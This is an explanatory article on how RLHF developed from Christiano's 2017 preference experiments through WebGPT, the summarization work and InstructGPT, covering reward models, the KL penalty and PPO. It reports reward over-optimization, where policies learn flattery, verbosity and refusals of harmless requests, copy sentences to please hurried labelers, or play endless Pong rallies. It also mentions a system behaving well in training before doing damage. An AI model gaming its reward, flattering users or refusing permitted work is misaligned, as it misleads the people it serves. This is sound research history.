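# From imitation to human preferences: how RLHF was adopted between InstructGPT and ChatGPT

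## Two ways to train a language model: copying answers and scoring them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. People compare answers, a separate network learns to predict which ones they prefer, and further training pushes the language model toward answers that this network scores highly. The AI company OpenAI used the method on its model GPT-3 and announced the result, InstructGPT, in January 2022. ChatGPT came out that November. Until then, developers had made language models useful mainly by imitation. The models first learned to predict text that people had written, then to copy example answers written by people. RLHF is added after this imitation training.

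### What a base model imitates

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token, a word or part of a word, that could come next. To write, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Training uses existing text and, at each position, adjusts the network to give a slightly higher probability to the token that actually came next. Nathan Lambert says in *Lecture 1* of his course on RLHF that developers often train on 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more.

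A model with only this training is called a base model, and it has learned to imitate human writing in general. John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and led the creation of ChatGPT, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)* that such a model produces text resembling random web pages and can take on all sorts of personas. A helpful assistant is one of those personas, but the training doesn't single it out.

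OpenAI's announcement of InstructGPT, *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, contains the standard example. Given the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences", GPT-3 replied with four similar requests, about gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. This is a reasonable prediction, because a line like that often appears on the web in a list of similar lines, such as on a worksheet, and the next item is the most likely continuation. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, said in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), "It's trying to guess a pattern if this was text on a random webpage."

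Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) give similar examples in the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Asked in French for a story about a time-traveling frog, GPT-3 produced more story assignments in French. Asked what a list in a piece of code was for, it produced four multiple-choice options and stopped. They chose these prompts to illustrate the problem, and they add that GPT-3 does answer the code question about half the time, so it has some ability to answer. The base model spreads its probability over all plausible continuations, and only some of those are answers. Users of GPT-3 worked around this by changing the prompt, typically placing a few questions and answers before the real question so that an answer became the obvious continuation.

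OpenAI similarly described its later training as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had. This training used less than 2% of the compute and data used for the base model, so it had limited room to teach the model anything new.

### Copying demonstrations

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) narrows what the model imitates. People write good answers, called demonstrations, to a set of prompts. Training continues on these demonstrations as before, raising the probability of each token given the prompt and the tokens so far. With enough demonstrations, the model learns to write in a similar way even on prompts that have none.

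Instruction tuning is SFT on many tasks phrased as instructions, in the hope that the model will also follow instructions for tasks it wasn't trained on. Wei, Bosma and colleagues introduced the term in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021). They rewrote more than 60 existing research datasets as instructions and tested their model on kinds of task they had left out of the training.

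Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* that SFT is closely related to behavior cloning, an older technique in which a machine learns a skill by copying recordings of an expert, and that it has the same weaknesses. The result depends heavily on the quality of the demonstrations, and errors can compound. During training the model always continues text written by a person, but in use it continues its own. One odd sentence can then lead to a situation that no demonstration covers, where the next sentence is more likely to go wrong too.

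### Learning a score from comparisons

RLHF uses comparisons, which are people's judgments that one answer to a prompt is better than another. Comparing answers is easier than writing a good one, and people can often do it when they could not have written either answer. Lambert gives the example of poetry, where most readers can tell which of two poems is better but few can write a masterpiece. Comparisons also do not require anyone to define "helpful".

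Ouyang and colleagues started with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on demonstrations. Their labelers then ranked several model answers to each prompt, and the team used these rankings to train a reward model. The reward model, which they built from the fine-tuned language model, takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. Training adjusts it to give higher numbers to the answers people preferred. It can then score answers that no person has seen.

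The last step trains the language model to raise that score. Researchers call the model at this stage the policy, the reinforcement learning term for a rule that chooses an action in each situation. Here, the action is an answer. The policy generates an answer to a prompt, and the reward model scores it. An algorithm then makes similar answers more probable if the score was higher than the policy usually gets, and less probable if it was lower. InstructGPT and ChatGPT used proximal policy optimization (PPO) for this. The process repeats over many thousands of prompts. The KL penalty, which is subtracted from the reward, grows as the policy moves away from the supervised model it started from.

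SFT works token by token, while the reward model scores the answer as a whole. A demonstration that is correct except for one wrong date is almost identical, as training data, to a fully correct one. But a reader who knows the date and has to choose between the two would decide almost entirely on the date.

### One prompt, one demonstration, three answers

Take the moon-landing prompt again, this time with invented answers. A labeler writes this demonstration: "Astronauts flew to the moon in a rocket. They walked around, picked up some rocks and came home." A model with a little fine-tuning behind it, which still slips now and then into its old habits, produces three answers:

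- The kangaroo answer: "Three astronauts flew for four days to get to the moon. Two of them climbed down a ladder and hopped about like kangaroos, because on the moon you weigh much less."
- The encyclopedia answer: "On 20 July 1969 the lunar module of Apollo 11 descended to the Sea of Tranquility with Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin aboard."
- The list: "Explain gravity to a 6 year old. Explain evolution to a 6 year old."

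The labeler ranks them in that order, and quite possibly prefers the kangaroo answer to the demonstration. Starting from the same model, SFT on the demonstration and preference training on the ranking change the probabilities roughly as follows.

| Answer | SFT on the demonstration | Preference training on the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Rises throughout | No direct push; rises if it resembles answers that score well |
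| Kangaroo answer | May rise a little at first, then falls | Rises |
| Encyclopedia answer | May rise a little at first, then falls | Rises or falls, depending on what else the policy produces |
| List | Falls, perhaps after a slight rise | Falls |

The SFT column is based on an experiment by Ren and Sutherland (2024) in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. They fine-tuned small models (up to 2.8 billion parameters) on 5,000 preferred answers and tracked the probabilities the models gave to various answers to the same prompts. The training answer became steadily more probable. Rewordings of it and the answer that people had rejected became slightly more probable at first and then less so, although neither was in the training data. Ren and Sutherland's explanation is that raising the probability of one answer also raises that of similar answers, but the probabilities of all possible answers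 must sum to one, and this constraint eventually outweighs the first effect. Strings of random words, which don't resemble the training answer, became less probable from the start.

So SFT makes the list less likely, since no demonstration looks like one. But its training data doesn't include the labeler's judgment that the kangaroo answer is better than the encyclopedia answer. If SFT favors one of them, it is because that answer looks more like the demonstration. Preference training uses the labeler's ranking directly, including which answers to avoid.

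The two methods also differ in where the answers come from. Training is on-policy when it uses answers that the current model produced, as with the three samples here. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) classes SFT as off-policy, because someone outside the model chose the answers. On-policy training addresses the mistakes the model actually makes. It also uses only answers the model can produce, whereas Schulman told Patel that even excellent human-written answers are hard for a model to fit, because it might not be capable of producing them. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) compared a range of methods and found that those that sample on-policy or make bad answers less likely generally did better than those that only make good answers more likely.

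The right-hand column of the table simplifies real training. Ren and Sutherland also tested direct preference optimization (DPO), a later method that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. When they used a fixed set of answers that the model had not written, even the preferred answer often became less probable. Training strongly against a rejected answer that was already improbable also lowered the probability of nearly everything else, and most of that probability shifted to whatever the model already favored. The preferred answer still became more probable relative to the rejected one, which is all that training on comparisons requires.

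Copying and scoring also overlap more than their names suggest. Jiang and colleagues show that SFT can be written as a special case of reinforcement learning in which the model earns a reward only for reproducing the demonstration exactly. Developers can also sample many answers, keep those that people rate highest and run ordinary SFT on them, which is part of what OpenAI did under the name FeedME. The training step is still pure imitation, but people's ratings determine which answers the model imitates.

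### Why the difference matters for alignment

Ouyang and colleagues use "alignment" to mean getting a model to act in accordance with its user's intentions, including unstated ones such as not being misled. They call next-token prediction "misaligned" because predicting the text of a web page is a different goal from helping a person. SFT and RLHF both bring the training goal closer to helping the user, but SFT trains the model to imitate example answers, while RLHF trains it to produce answers that score well.

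Imitation trains a model to write what a person would write. A model that copies its demonstrators perfectly is about as good as they are and makes the same mistakes, so its failures should mostly be recognizable. But Ren and Sutherland found that SFT also made a model more likely to answer one question with the answer to another from the training set, an odd side effect that they suggest is one source of made-up facts.

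Optimization moves the policy toward the answers that score highest, whether or not a person would have written them. This is how a policy could come to do better than its demonstrators: the kangaroo answer outscores the others because it is better, although nobody supplied it. But the score is only a prediction of human approval, so an answer can also score well because the prediction is wrong. If the labelers read quickly and tend to like vivid answers, a version in which the astronauts jump as high as a house may score even higher. Training will then move the policy toward that version, although it is false and no careful demonstrator would have written it. Over-optimization means pushing the reward model's score past the point where people like the answers better. Lambert lists long-winded answers, flattery, and refusals of harmless requests as the usual symptoms. The main defense is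 the KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to the imitator it started as, so a stronger penalty also gives up some of the possible improvement.

People disagree about how worrying this is. Schulman told Patel that RLHF "does feel very safe", because the model is only trying to produce a message that pleases a human and has no concern with anything else in the world. That addresses the fear of a system with goals of its own, but it is less reassuring about the astronauts jumping as high as a house, where pleasing the reader is the problem. It also matters which humans the message has to please. For InstructGPT they were about 40 contractors working from OpenAI's instructions, who agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues say explicitly that they aligned the model to this group's preferences, not to human values in general.

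Which effect is larger in practice depends on how much people prefer the optimized answers to those of a well-trained imitator, and on how far training can raise the score before the answers stop improving.

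## Human feedback and instruction tuning before InstructGPT, 2017–2021

By the end of 2021, researchers had trained language models both to imitate human examples and to learn from human comparisons of outputs. A group at OpenAI used comparisons, first with simulated robots and video games, then with summaries and answers to questions. Teams at Google and elsewhere stayed with imitation and looked for better examples. The feedback experiments produced more striking results, but they rarely included a model trained by imitation with as much care and money, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from the feedback.

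### Backflips and Atari games

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and for many tasks nobody knows how to write one. If a robot is supposed to scramble an egg, a formula based on its sensor readings would probably capture only part of what people want, and the robot would optimize for that part. Demonstrations don't help if the robot's body is so unlike a human one that nobody can steer it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) asked people which of two attempts looked better. The idea was several years old, but earlier work had applied it to much simpler tasks.

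Three processes ran at once. The policy acted in a simulator and trained on a predicted reward. People watched pairs of clips from its attempts, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better one, called it a tie or skipped the pair. A reward model trained on all the choices so far and supplied the predicted reward. To connect scores with choices, the team used the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that works much like chess ratings:

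$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two clips. The chance that a person picks A is 50% if the scores are equal, about 73% if A leads by one point, and about 95% if A leads by three. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, since people sometimes click the wrong clip even when the choice is obvious. Later reward models for language use the same idea but score whole answers instead of clips.

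On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to come close to ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. The team collected 5,500 comparisons for each of seven Atari games, with mixed results. In Qbert, the policy never learned to beat the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro, it did better than a standard algorithm trained on the real score. Random play rarely passes another car, so the score gives an untrained policy little to learn from, but people gave credit for any progress toward passing one.

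In the best-known result, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 human comparisons that took less than an hour. It learned without a hand-written reward or a demonstration. Human time was also affordable. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing.

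They also found that if people judged only clips from the beginning of training, the reward model's scores became unreliable, because the policy moved on to behavior that the model had never seen. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so it played endless identical rallies.

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) added an imitation step before this process. The policy first copied expert play, then improved on it using a reward model trained on both preferences and demonstrations. The second step was included because imitation alone can't make a policy much better than the people it copies.

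### Why an alignment team wanted a basic method

Paul Christiano explained years later, in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, why he had worked on human feedback at OpenAI in 2017. The company had no language model to sell then, and the people behind the work weren't trying to build one. Christiano thought the simplest plausible way to align a powerful AI was to have people rate its actions by how much they expected to like the consequences, and to train it toward the actions they rated highly. He also expected the simple version to run into trouble, because people can't always tell what an action will lead to, and a system might behave well throughout training and then do damage too quickly for anyone to intervene.

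Christiano was more interested in possible fixes. In iterated amplification, a person works on a hard question with the help of AI systems that handle parts of it, and a model trains on the result. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides and a person judges. Both methods aim to get better judgments from people, and both require training a model on those judgments, which are expensive. According to Christiano, most machine learning researchers he talked to before 2017, and many in alignment, thought that training on expensive human judgments was impractical, so they had little reason to care about its deeper flaws.

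Christiano argues that the basic method had to come first, because research on a speculative problem that RLHF wouldn't fix is unconvincing when nobody has implemented RLHF or observed the problem. A working version would also help alignment researchers choose what to work on, because in his view much of the earlier research was needed only if learning from people required an impossible number of human judgments.

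This defense was written after ChatGPT had made the method famous and controversial, but the earlier papers support it. Christiano and colleagues opened their paper with the worry that AI systems' objectives might not match human values. The team's first language model paper, from 2019, names amplification and debate as methods that will need this kind of communication between people and models.

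Critics in the AI safety community object that the work makes models more useful and therefore more profitable, which speeds up the arrival of dangerous ones. Christiano replies that the effect was small. He estimates, in what he calls a wild guess, that his own work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. Whether that estimate is too low depends a good deal on how much RLHF contributed to ChatGPT's success.

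Language was the obvious next domain because people can use it to express complicated wishes. In mid-2017 Christiano and Alec Radford, an OpenAI researcher, built a prototype on LSTMs, the networks commonly used for language models before the transformer design behind GPT, but Christiano writes that it "didn't look promising enough to scale up". He had hoped to finish a language model version in the first half of 2018 and a prototype of amplification by the end of that year, and says both estimates were about 2.5 times too optimistic. Geoffrey Irving, who had joined OpenAI to work first on RLHF and then on debate, built a larger team in 2018. Its first results came out in 2019.

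### Labelers who rewarded copying

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, worked with a version of GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, that had 774 million parameters. Labelers saw four outputs and picked the best one. The policy then trained on this reward:

$$\text{reward} = s - \beta \log \frac{p_{\text{policy}}}{p_{\text{start}}}$$

Here $s$ is the reward model's score for the output, and the part after the minus sign is the KL penalty. It compares the policy's probability of producing the output, $p_{\text{policy}}$, with the starting model's, $p_{\text{start}}$, and $\beta$ sets the penalty's weight. An output that the starting model would almost never have written needs a very high score to offset the penalty. Without the penalty, a policy trained to write cheerful text produced strings such as "easily easily easily".

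Models needed few human labels to learn simple styles. Labelers preferred continuations from a model trained on 5,000 human judgments to the original model's 88% of the time when the goal was positive text and 86% of the time when it was vivid description. They preferred the positive text to that of a policy optimized against a sentiment classifier trained on Amazon reviews 77% of the time.

In summarization, by contrast, the policy trained with 60,000 labels learned to copy whole sentences from the source, which it did 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. Labelers preferred its output to the human-written summaries in the datasets for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles. But they liked it less than an even cruder method, which copied the first three sentences of every text.

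Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations for why labelers preferred copied sentences. The first is that copied sentences are usually true. When the team checked 30 summaries from each of two datasets, the copying model was accurate in 26 and 29 of them, while a model fine-tuned on human-written summaries was accurate in 8 and 19. The team had instructed labelers to penalize inaccuracy but hadn't mentioned copying. Accuracy doesn't explain, however, why labelers preferred copied sentences to summaries that people had written. The team suspected that some labelers were mainly checking for copying because it is quick to do. Team members agreed with each other on the best of four summaries about 60% of the time, but with the labelers less than half the time. Labels also came in continuously while the policy trained, so a careless labeler's work could reach the reward model before anyone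 noticed.

The model copied much less when the team fine-tuned it on human-written summaries before applying the feedback. It then copied whole sentences only 6% of the time on Reddit and 30% on news. But its paraphrases were often wrong, and labelers preferred the copying model by about three or four to one. The method had successfully optimized for what the labelers rewarded, which wasn't what the researchers had wanted from a summary.

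A coding mistake gave a cruder example of the same point. It reversed the sign of the reward, and also affected the KL penalty so that the text stayed fluent. Because the labelers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit continuations, the policy learned to write only those, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem only after it had finished.

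### Better labels and better summaries

The follow-up, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020), changed how the team worked with its labelers. The researchers collected comparisons in large batches between rounds of training, which left time to check them. They gave labelers detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and regularly told them how they were doing. Labelers now agreed with the researchers 77% of the time on which of two summaries was better, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another.

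"Learning to summarize from human feedback" (2020) trained GPT-3-style models to summarize Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens, using nearly the same steps that OpenAI later used for InstructGPT. The demonstrations were summaries that the posters had written themselves, and the dataset of human preferences grew to 64,832 comparisons.

People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to the original human-written ones 61% of the time. Summaries from a model ten times larger with only supervised training were preferred 43% of the time. A 6.7-billion-parameter model trained with feedback did better than both. Labelers gave 45% of its summaries the top score of 7 out of 7, compared with 20% for the supervised model of the same size and 23% for the human summaries. Without further training, it also summarized news articles almost as well as a model of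 the same size fine-tuned on news.

The gap between feedback and supervised training may look larger than it is, partly because the feedback-trained models wrote longer summaries. Stiennon and colleagues estimate that length explains about a third of the difference at 6.7 billion parameters. The reward model was also biased toward longer summaries. When labelers improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the new version 76% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time.

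The more serious problem is that the supervised models learned to imitate summaries that Reddit users had dashed off at the end of their posts. One post in the paper is by a 20-year-old who says he has had a girlfriend but never been on an actual date. His own summary begins "First date after 3 years in a relationship", which is confusing. The feedback model wrote "Going on my first ever date tomorrow, cycling to the beach." The comparisons used to train the feedback model took trained labelers thousands of hours. Stiennon and colleagues say they couldn't afford the obvious control, which was to spend a similar amount on high-quality demonstrations and train a supervised model on those. So the experiment shows that careful feedback beats imitation of casual Reddit summaries by a wide margin, but some of that margin might have come from the labelers' care rather than from the use of feedback.

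"Learning to summarize from human feedback" tested how far optimization could go by training a series of policies against an earlier reward model, each allowed to move further from the supervised model. The summaries got better for a while, then worse, until the reward model tended to give higher scores to the summaries people liked less. Optimizing for ROUGE, an older automatic measure that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one, made quality peak sooner and at a lower level. Later research worked out how over-optimization against a reward model depends on the model's size.

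According to Christiano, the method now seemed ready for production, and some of the team, led by Ryan Lowe, began applying it to OpenAI's products. Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021, and Jan Leike took over the team.

### Picking the best of 64 answers

John Schulman came to human feedback after years of work on reinforcement learning algorithms, including PPO. Outside a simulator, those algorithms need someone to judge what counts as good. He told the podcast TalkRL that he had been amazed by how smart GPT-3 was, and that the next frontier was to make such models useful.

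*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes a project that gave GPT-3 a text-only web browser and had it answer questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", with references. The model could search, click on links, scroll and quote passages, and then wrote an answer from its quotes. It needed demonstrations to get started because its earlier training had not shown it the browser's commands. The team collected about 6,000 demonstrations and 21,500 comparisons. The references were there partly for the labelers, who often knew nothing about the topic but could at least check whether a source supported a claim. Nakano and colleagues warn that this also rewards a model for picking sources that will convince a labeler, even if they don't reflect the evidence fairly.

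WebGPT used the same reward model in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO. The other was rejection sampling, or best-of-n, in which the model is left unchanged and generates several answers, and the user sees the one the reward model scores highest. People preferred the best of 64 answers to a single answer from the imitation-trained model 68% of the time. They preferred answers from the model trained with reinforcement learning to those from the imitation-trained model 58% of the time. Combining the two methods was hardly better than best-of-64 alone, so the team left reinforcement learning out of its final system.

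The reward model clearly helped, but reinforcement learning added little further benefit. Nakano and colleagues suggest several reasons. With 64 attempts, the model can visit many more web pages and choose with hindsight. The reward model had trained mostly on answers from imitation and best-of-n, so it may have been easier to exploit through reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also makes a policy's answers more alike, which leaves best-of-n less variety to choose from. But it uses most of its compute during training, a large practical advantage over best-of-64, which generates 64 answers to every question.

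The team tuned the imitation-trained model, choosing how long to train it and how much randomness to allow in its answers. This alone closed much of the gap they had originally seen between imitation and reinforcement learning.

People preferred the final system's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. Nakano and colleagues take the first number as a sign that human feedback is essential, because a model that only imitates its demonstrators shouldn't be preferred to them more than half the time. They add that such a model might still be preferred if it were more consistent than the demonstrators.

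### Better examples to imitate

The competing approach, instruction tuning, aimed to close a gap in GPT-3's performance. GPT-3 could already do many tasks if the prompt included a few solved examples (few-shot prompting), but it did much worse on tasks like reading comprehension when given only a request (zero-shot prompting). Wei and colleagues took a Google model with 137 billion parameters, wrote ten phrasings of the task for each of their datasets, and trained a separate model for every group of tasks they held out. FLAN, as they called the result, beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets, and on 10 of them it also beat few-shot GPT-3.

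When Wei and colleagues trained on the same data without the instructions, or with only the name of the dataset, performance on new tasks was substantially worse. But FLAN gained little on tasks that already amount to continuing a text, such as choosing the right ending for a sentence. Instruction tuning also made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks, perhaps because learning the training tasks used up all their capacity.

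That last finding didn't hold everywhere. In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Webson, Raffel and colleagues (2021) got strong results with T0, a model of 11 billion parameters. They put out an open call for prompts, and 36 contributors from 24 institutions wrote many of them in their own styles. T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets it hadn't trained on, at about a sixteenth of the size. Unlike FLAN, T0 had one part that read the input and another that wrote the output, so it's hard to say what explains the different results.

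FLAN and T0 showed that imitation could teach a model to follow instructions in general. But almost all the tasks they were tested on had a short correct answer, such as deciding whether one sentence implies another. Few people ask an assistant to do that. They might ask for a story or advice, where many answers are acceptable but vary widely in quality. For this reason, Ouyang and colleagues later compared InstructGPT with models trained on the FLAN and T0 data.

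In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, Solaiman and Dennison (2021) at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on just 80 open-ended questions and answers, most of them on broad topics such as history and science. A professional writer wrote the answers, between 40 and 340 words long, to fit positions the researchers had set out in advance. For example, the answer to "What makes a person beautiful?" explains that standards differ between people and cultures. The researchers then added examples on topics where the model still did badly.

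Human raters found that the fine-tuned models' answers fit the intended positions better, and the effect was greatest in the largest models. The full-size model stayed within about 1% of the original's accuracy on most standard tests. As a control, Solaiman and Dennison fine-tuned the same models on 100 well-written passages from books and Wikipedia. This made their output somewhat less toxic, but fine-tuning on the 80 chosen answers reduced toxicity much more. The experiment shows that a large model can learn a manner of answering from very few well-chosen demonstrations. However, all the test questions were about the sensitive topics the project set out to improve, so the results don't show whether 80 examples would make a good general assistant.

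OpenAI's first instruction-following product also relied on imitation. The company began a trial of it in January 2021 on its API, the service through which developers use its models, and the first versions had learned from demonstrations alone. Research on comparisons had begun more than three years earlier, but OpenAI had not yet applied it to the instruction-following models that customers used.

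Google's conversational model LaMDA, built on the same base model as FLAN, fits neither approach neatly. Human judgments helped to choose its replies without reinforcement learning, much as they did in WebGPT's best-of-64. According to *LaMDA* (2022), crowdworkers labeled the model's replies for qualities such as safety and groundedness, meaning whether reliable sources support a reply's claims. Google fine-tuned the model on these labels to rate replies, then used the ratings to filter and rank candidates before the user saw one. Developers could adjust the filtering thresholds for different applications.

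### Where comparisons beat imitation

The most direct comparison of the two approaches came from Anthropic, which former OpenAI researchers had founded that year. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues first tested how well prompting alone worked. They placed 14 invented conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant, about 4,600 words in all, before each user's request. Large models kept up this role and often avoided harmful behavior, even though the assistant never refused anything in those conversations. Askell and colleagues saw this as a baseline that more complicated methods would have to beat.

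Askell and colleagues then trained models of up to 52 billion parameters in two ways on the same pairs of good and bad answers. Imitation models learned only from the good answer in each pair, while preference models learned to score the good answer above the bad one. To compare them on equal terms, they tested how well both kinds of model picked out the better answers. They took an imitation model's choice to be the answer to which it gave the higher average probability per token.

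Preference models did much better than imitation models on tasks where answers range from poor to excellent, such as summarization, and their lead tended to grow with model size. There was little difference on tasks where an answer is simply right or wrong, such as writing code that must pass tests. Askell and colleagues found this fairly intuitive. When quality comes in degrees, an imitation model has to train either on the few best answers or on many mediocre ones, which it will then copy, whereas it can learn from every correct answer when all of them are equally good. The imitation models in the coding test also had a head start because they had already been trained on a great deal of Python.

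This is a reason to expect comparisons to matter most for an assistant, since most of what people ask an assistant for can be done better or worse. But the experiment measured how well models could recognize a better answer, while an assistant has to write one. Askell and colleagues expected policies trained with reinforcement learning to benefit roughly in proportion, though they had not yet trained any.

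## InstructGPT in early 2022: the method and what its tests showed

For InstructGPT, OpenAI's alignment team applied the method it had developed on summaries to whatever customers asked GPT-3 to do. Ryan Lowe, interviewed with his colleague Long Ouyang in Arize's *OpenAI on Reinforcement Learning With Human Feedback (RLHF)*, recalled that Paul Christiano wrote the original proposal. Ouyang and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. At each size they compared GPT-3 itself, a model with SFT alone, and a model with both SFT and RLHF. The SFT models learned from paid, carefully instructed labelers, whereas those in the summarization work had copied Reddit users.

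### The prompts and the labelers

People rarely sent plain instructions to GPT-3, so the labelers had to write the first prompts themselves. Some were arbitrary tasks, some included several worked examples, and some were based on uses that people had described when they applied for access to the API. Once customers had access to a first model trained on demonstrations for these prompts, the team could collect the prompts customers typed into the Playground, a web page for trying out the models. OpenAI notified users there that it might train on what they wrote. The team kept at most about 200 prompts from any one customer, removed personal information from the training prompts, and tested the models on prompts from customers whose data it hadn't used in training.

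| Step | Training prompts | Written by labelers | Sent by customers | What labelers added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 | A demonstration for each prompt |
| Reward model | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 answers |
| PPO | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

About 46% of the customers' prompts asked the model to write something, such as a story or an advertisement, and another 11% asked for ideas. Classification and question answering, the staples of academic datasets, made up only about 18%.

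OpenAI hired about 40 labelers through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. It chose them with a screening test that measured how often they agreed with the researchers about rankings and about which texts were sensitive, and how well they answered delicate prompts. Of the 19 who filled in a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about three-quarters were under 35.

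The labelers put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first when they later judged the finished models. Those two qualities were what the team really cared about, but Ouyang and colleagues didn't prioritize them in training because that would have required difficult decisions, such as when a model should refuse a request.

### Step one: imitating demonstrations

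The team trained GPT-3 on the demonstrations for 16 epochs, or passes through the data. After one pass, the model was getting worse at predicting demonstrations it hadn't seen, which is normally a sign to stop. The team continued because people liked the answers better after more passes. It chose its final SFT models by the reward model's score, which predicted human preferences better than performance on unseen demonstrations did, so even the models trained purely by imitation benefited a little from the comparisons.

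The demonstrations were less varied than one might expect from their number. When a labeler wrote an instruction with several examples, the team turned it into several training items, each with a different example as the question and the rest in the prompt. If the instruction was to label the sentiment of tweets, for instance, each demonstration would be a single word. The median demonstration was 18 tokens long for a labeler-written prompt, compared with 39 for a customer's prompt.

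Lowe told Arize that demonstrations come first because they can change a model's behavior drastically, while RLHF is better for fine adjustments. If a model writes only terrible summaries, ranking them teaches it little, and showing it some good ones is more useful. But Ouyang said in the same interview that RLHF doesn't strictly require demonstrations. If a few examples in the prompt already produce acceptable answers, labelers can start ranking right away.

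### Step two: turning rankings into a score

Next, labelers ranked between four and nine model answers to the same prompt. This saves time because a ranking of $K$ answers settles $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, which is 6 pairs for four answers and 36 for nine. Most of the answers came from SFT models and some from earlier PPO models. The team then trained the reward model to minimize a loss, a number that measures how badly its scores fit the labelers' choices. For one prompt with $K$ ranked answers, the loss is:

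$$\text{loss} = -\frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{\text{pairs}} \log \sigma\big(s_{\text{better}} - s_{\text{worse}}\big)$$

- $s_{\text{better}}$ and $s_{\text{worse}}$ are the reward model's scores for the two answers in a pair. The "better" answer is the one the labeler preferred, whatever the scores.
- $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts the gap between the two scores into a probability. This is the Bradley–Terry formula from the backflip experiments, written differently.
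- The sum adds up all the pairs in the ranking, and the fraction in front divides by their number. This keeps a prompt with nine answers from counting six times as much as a prompt with four.

Suppose the reward model gives one answer a score of 1.2 and another a score of 0.2. The gap is 1, and $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.73, so the model predicts a 73% chance that a labeler will prefer the higher-scoring answer. If the labeler does, the loss for this pair is $-\log 0.73$, or 0.31. If the labeler prefers the other answer, the loss is $-\log 0.27$, or 1.31, and training changes the scores more. Two equal scores give a loss of 0.69 whichever answer the labeler picks.

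The loss depends only on the differences between scores, so adding five points to every score would leave it unchanged. This let the team shift the scores so that the labelers' demonstrations averaged zero. A positive score then means that the reward model rates an answer above the average demonstration.

An answer in a ranking of nine appears in eight pairs. When the team shuffled the pairs from all prompts together as separate data points, the reward model overfit in a single pass through the data. It did much better when the team put all the pairs from one prompt into the same update, which also meant the network had to process each answer only once.

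The reward model had 6 billion parameters, whatever the size of the policy. Training a 175B reward model was sometimes unstable, and using one would have required far more compute in the next step. Ouyang and colleagues tested how well reward models predicted the choices of new labelers by dividing the labelers into five groups and training on four groups at a time. The models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by the labelers they had learned from and 69.6% of those made by the group left out. Since two labelers agreed only about 73% of the time, there wasn't much room for improvement.

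### Step three: raising the score without drifting too far

The policy then trained on customers' prompts. In each episode, it wrote one answer to one prompt and received a reward. Training ran for 256,000 episodes, or about eight per prompt. PPO also trains a second network, the value function, which estimates how much reward to expect, and uses that estimate to judge whether an answer did better or worse than expected. Here the value function started as a copy of the reward model. PPO also limits how far a single round of updates can move the policy. At the setting used here, an update gains nothing by pushing a token's probability more than about 20% above or below what it was when the policy wrote the answer.

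The full objective, which training tries to make as large as possible, has three parts:

$$\text{objective} = \text{average}\left(s - \beta \log \frac{p_{\text{policy}}}{p_{\text{start}}}\right) + \gamma \times \text{average}\big(\log p_{\text{policy}}(t)\big)$$

The term $s$ is the reward model's score for an answer the policy wrote. The first average runs over customers' prompts and the policy's answers to them.

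The **KL penalty** is the same deduction as in the GPT-2 experiments. Here the starting model is supervised, and the weight $\beta$ was 0.02. The average logarithm of this fraction over the policy's own answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

**The pretraining mix.** The last part rewards the policy for giving a high probability to passages $t$ from GPT-3's original training data. This is the same next-token training that produced the base model, run alongside reinforcement learning. Its weight, $\gamma$, was 27.8.

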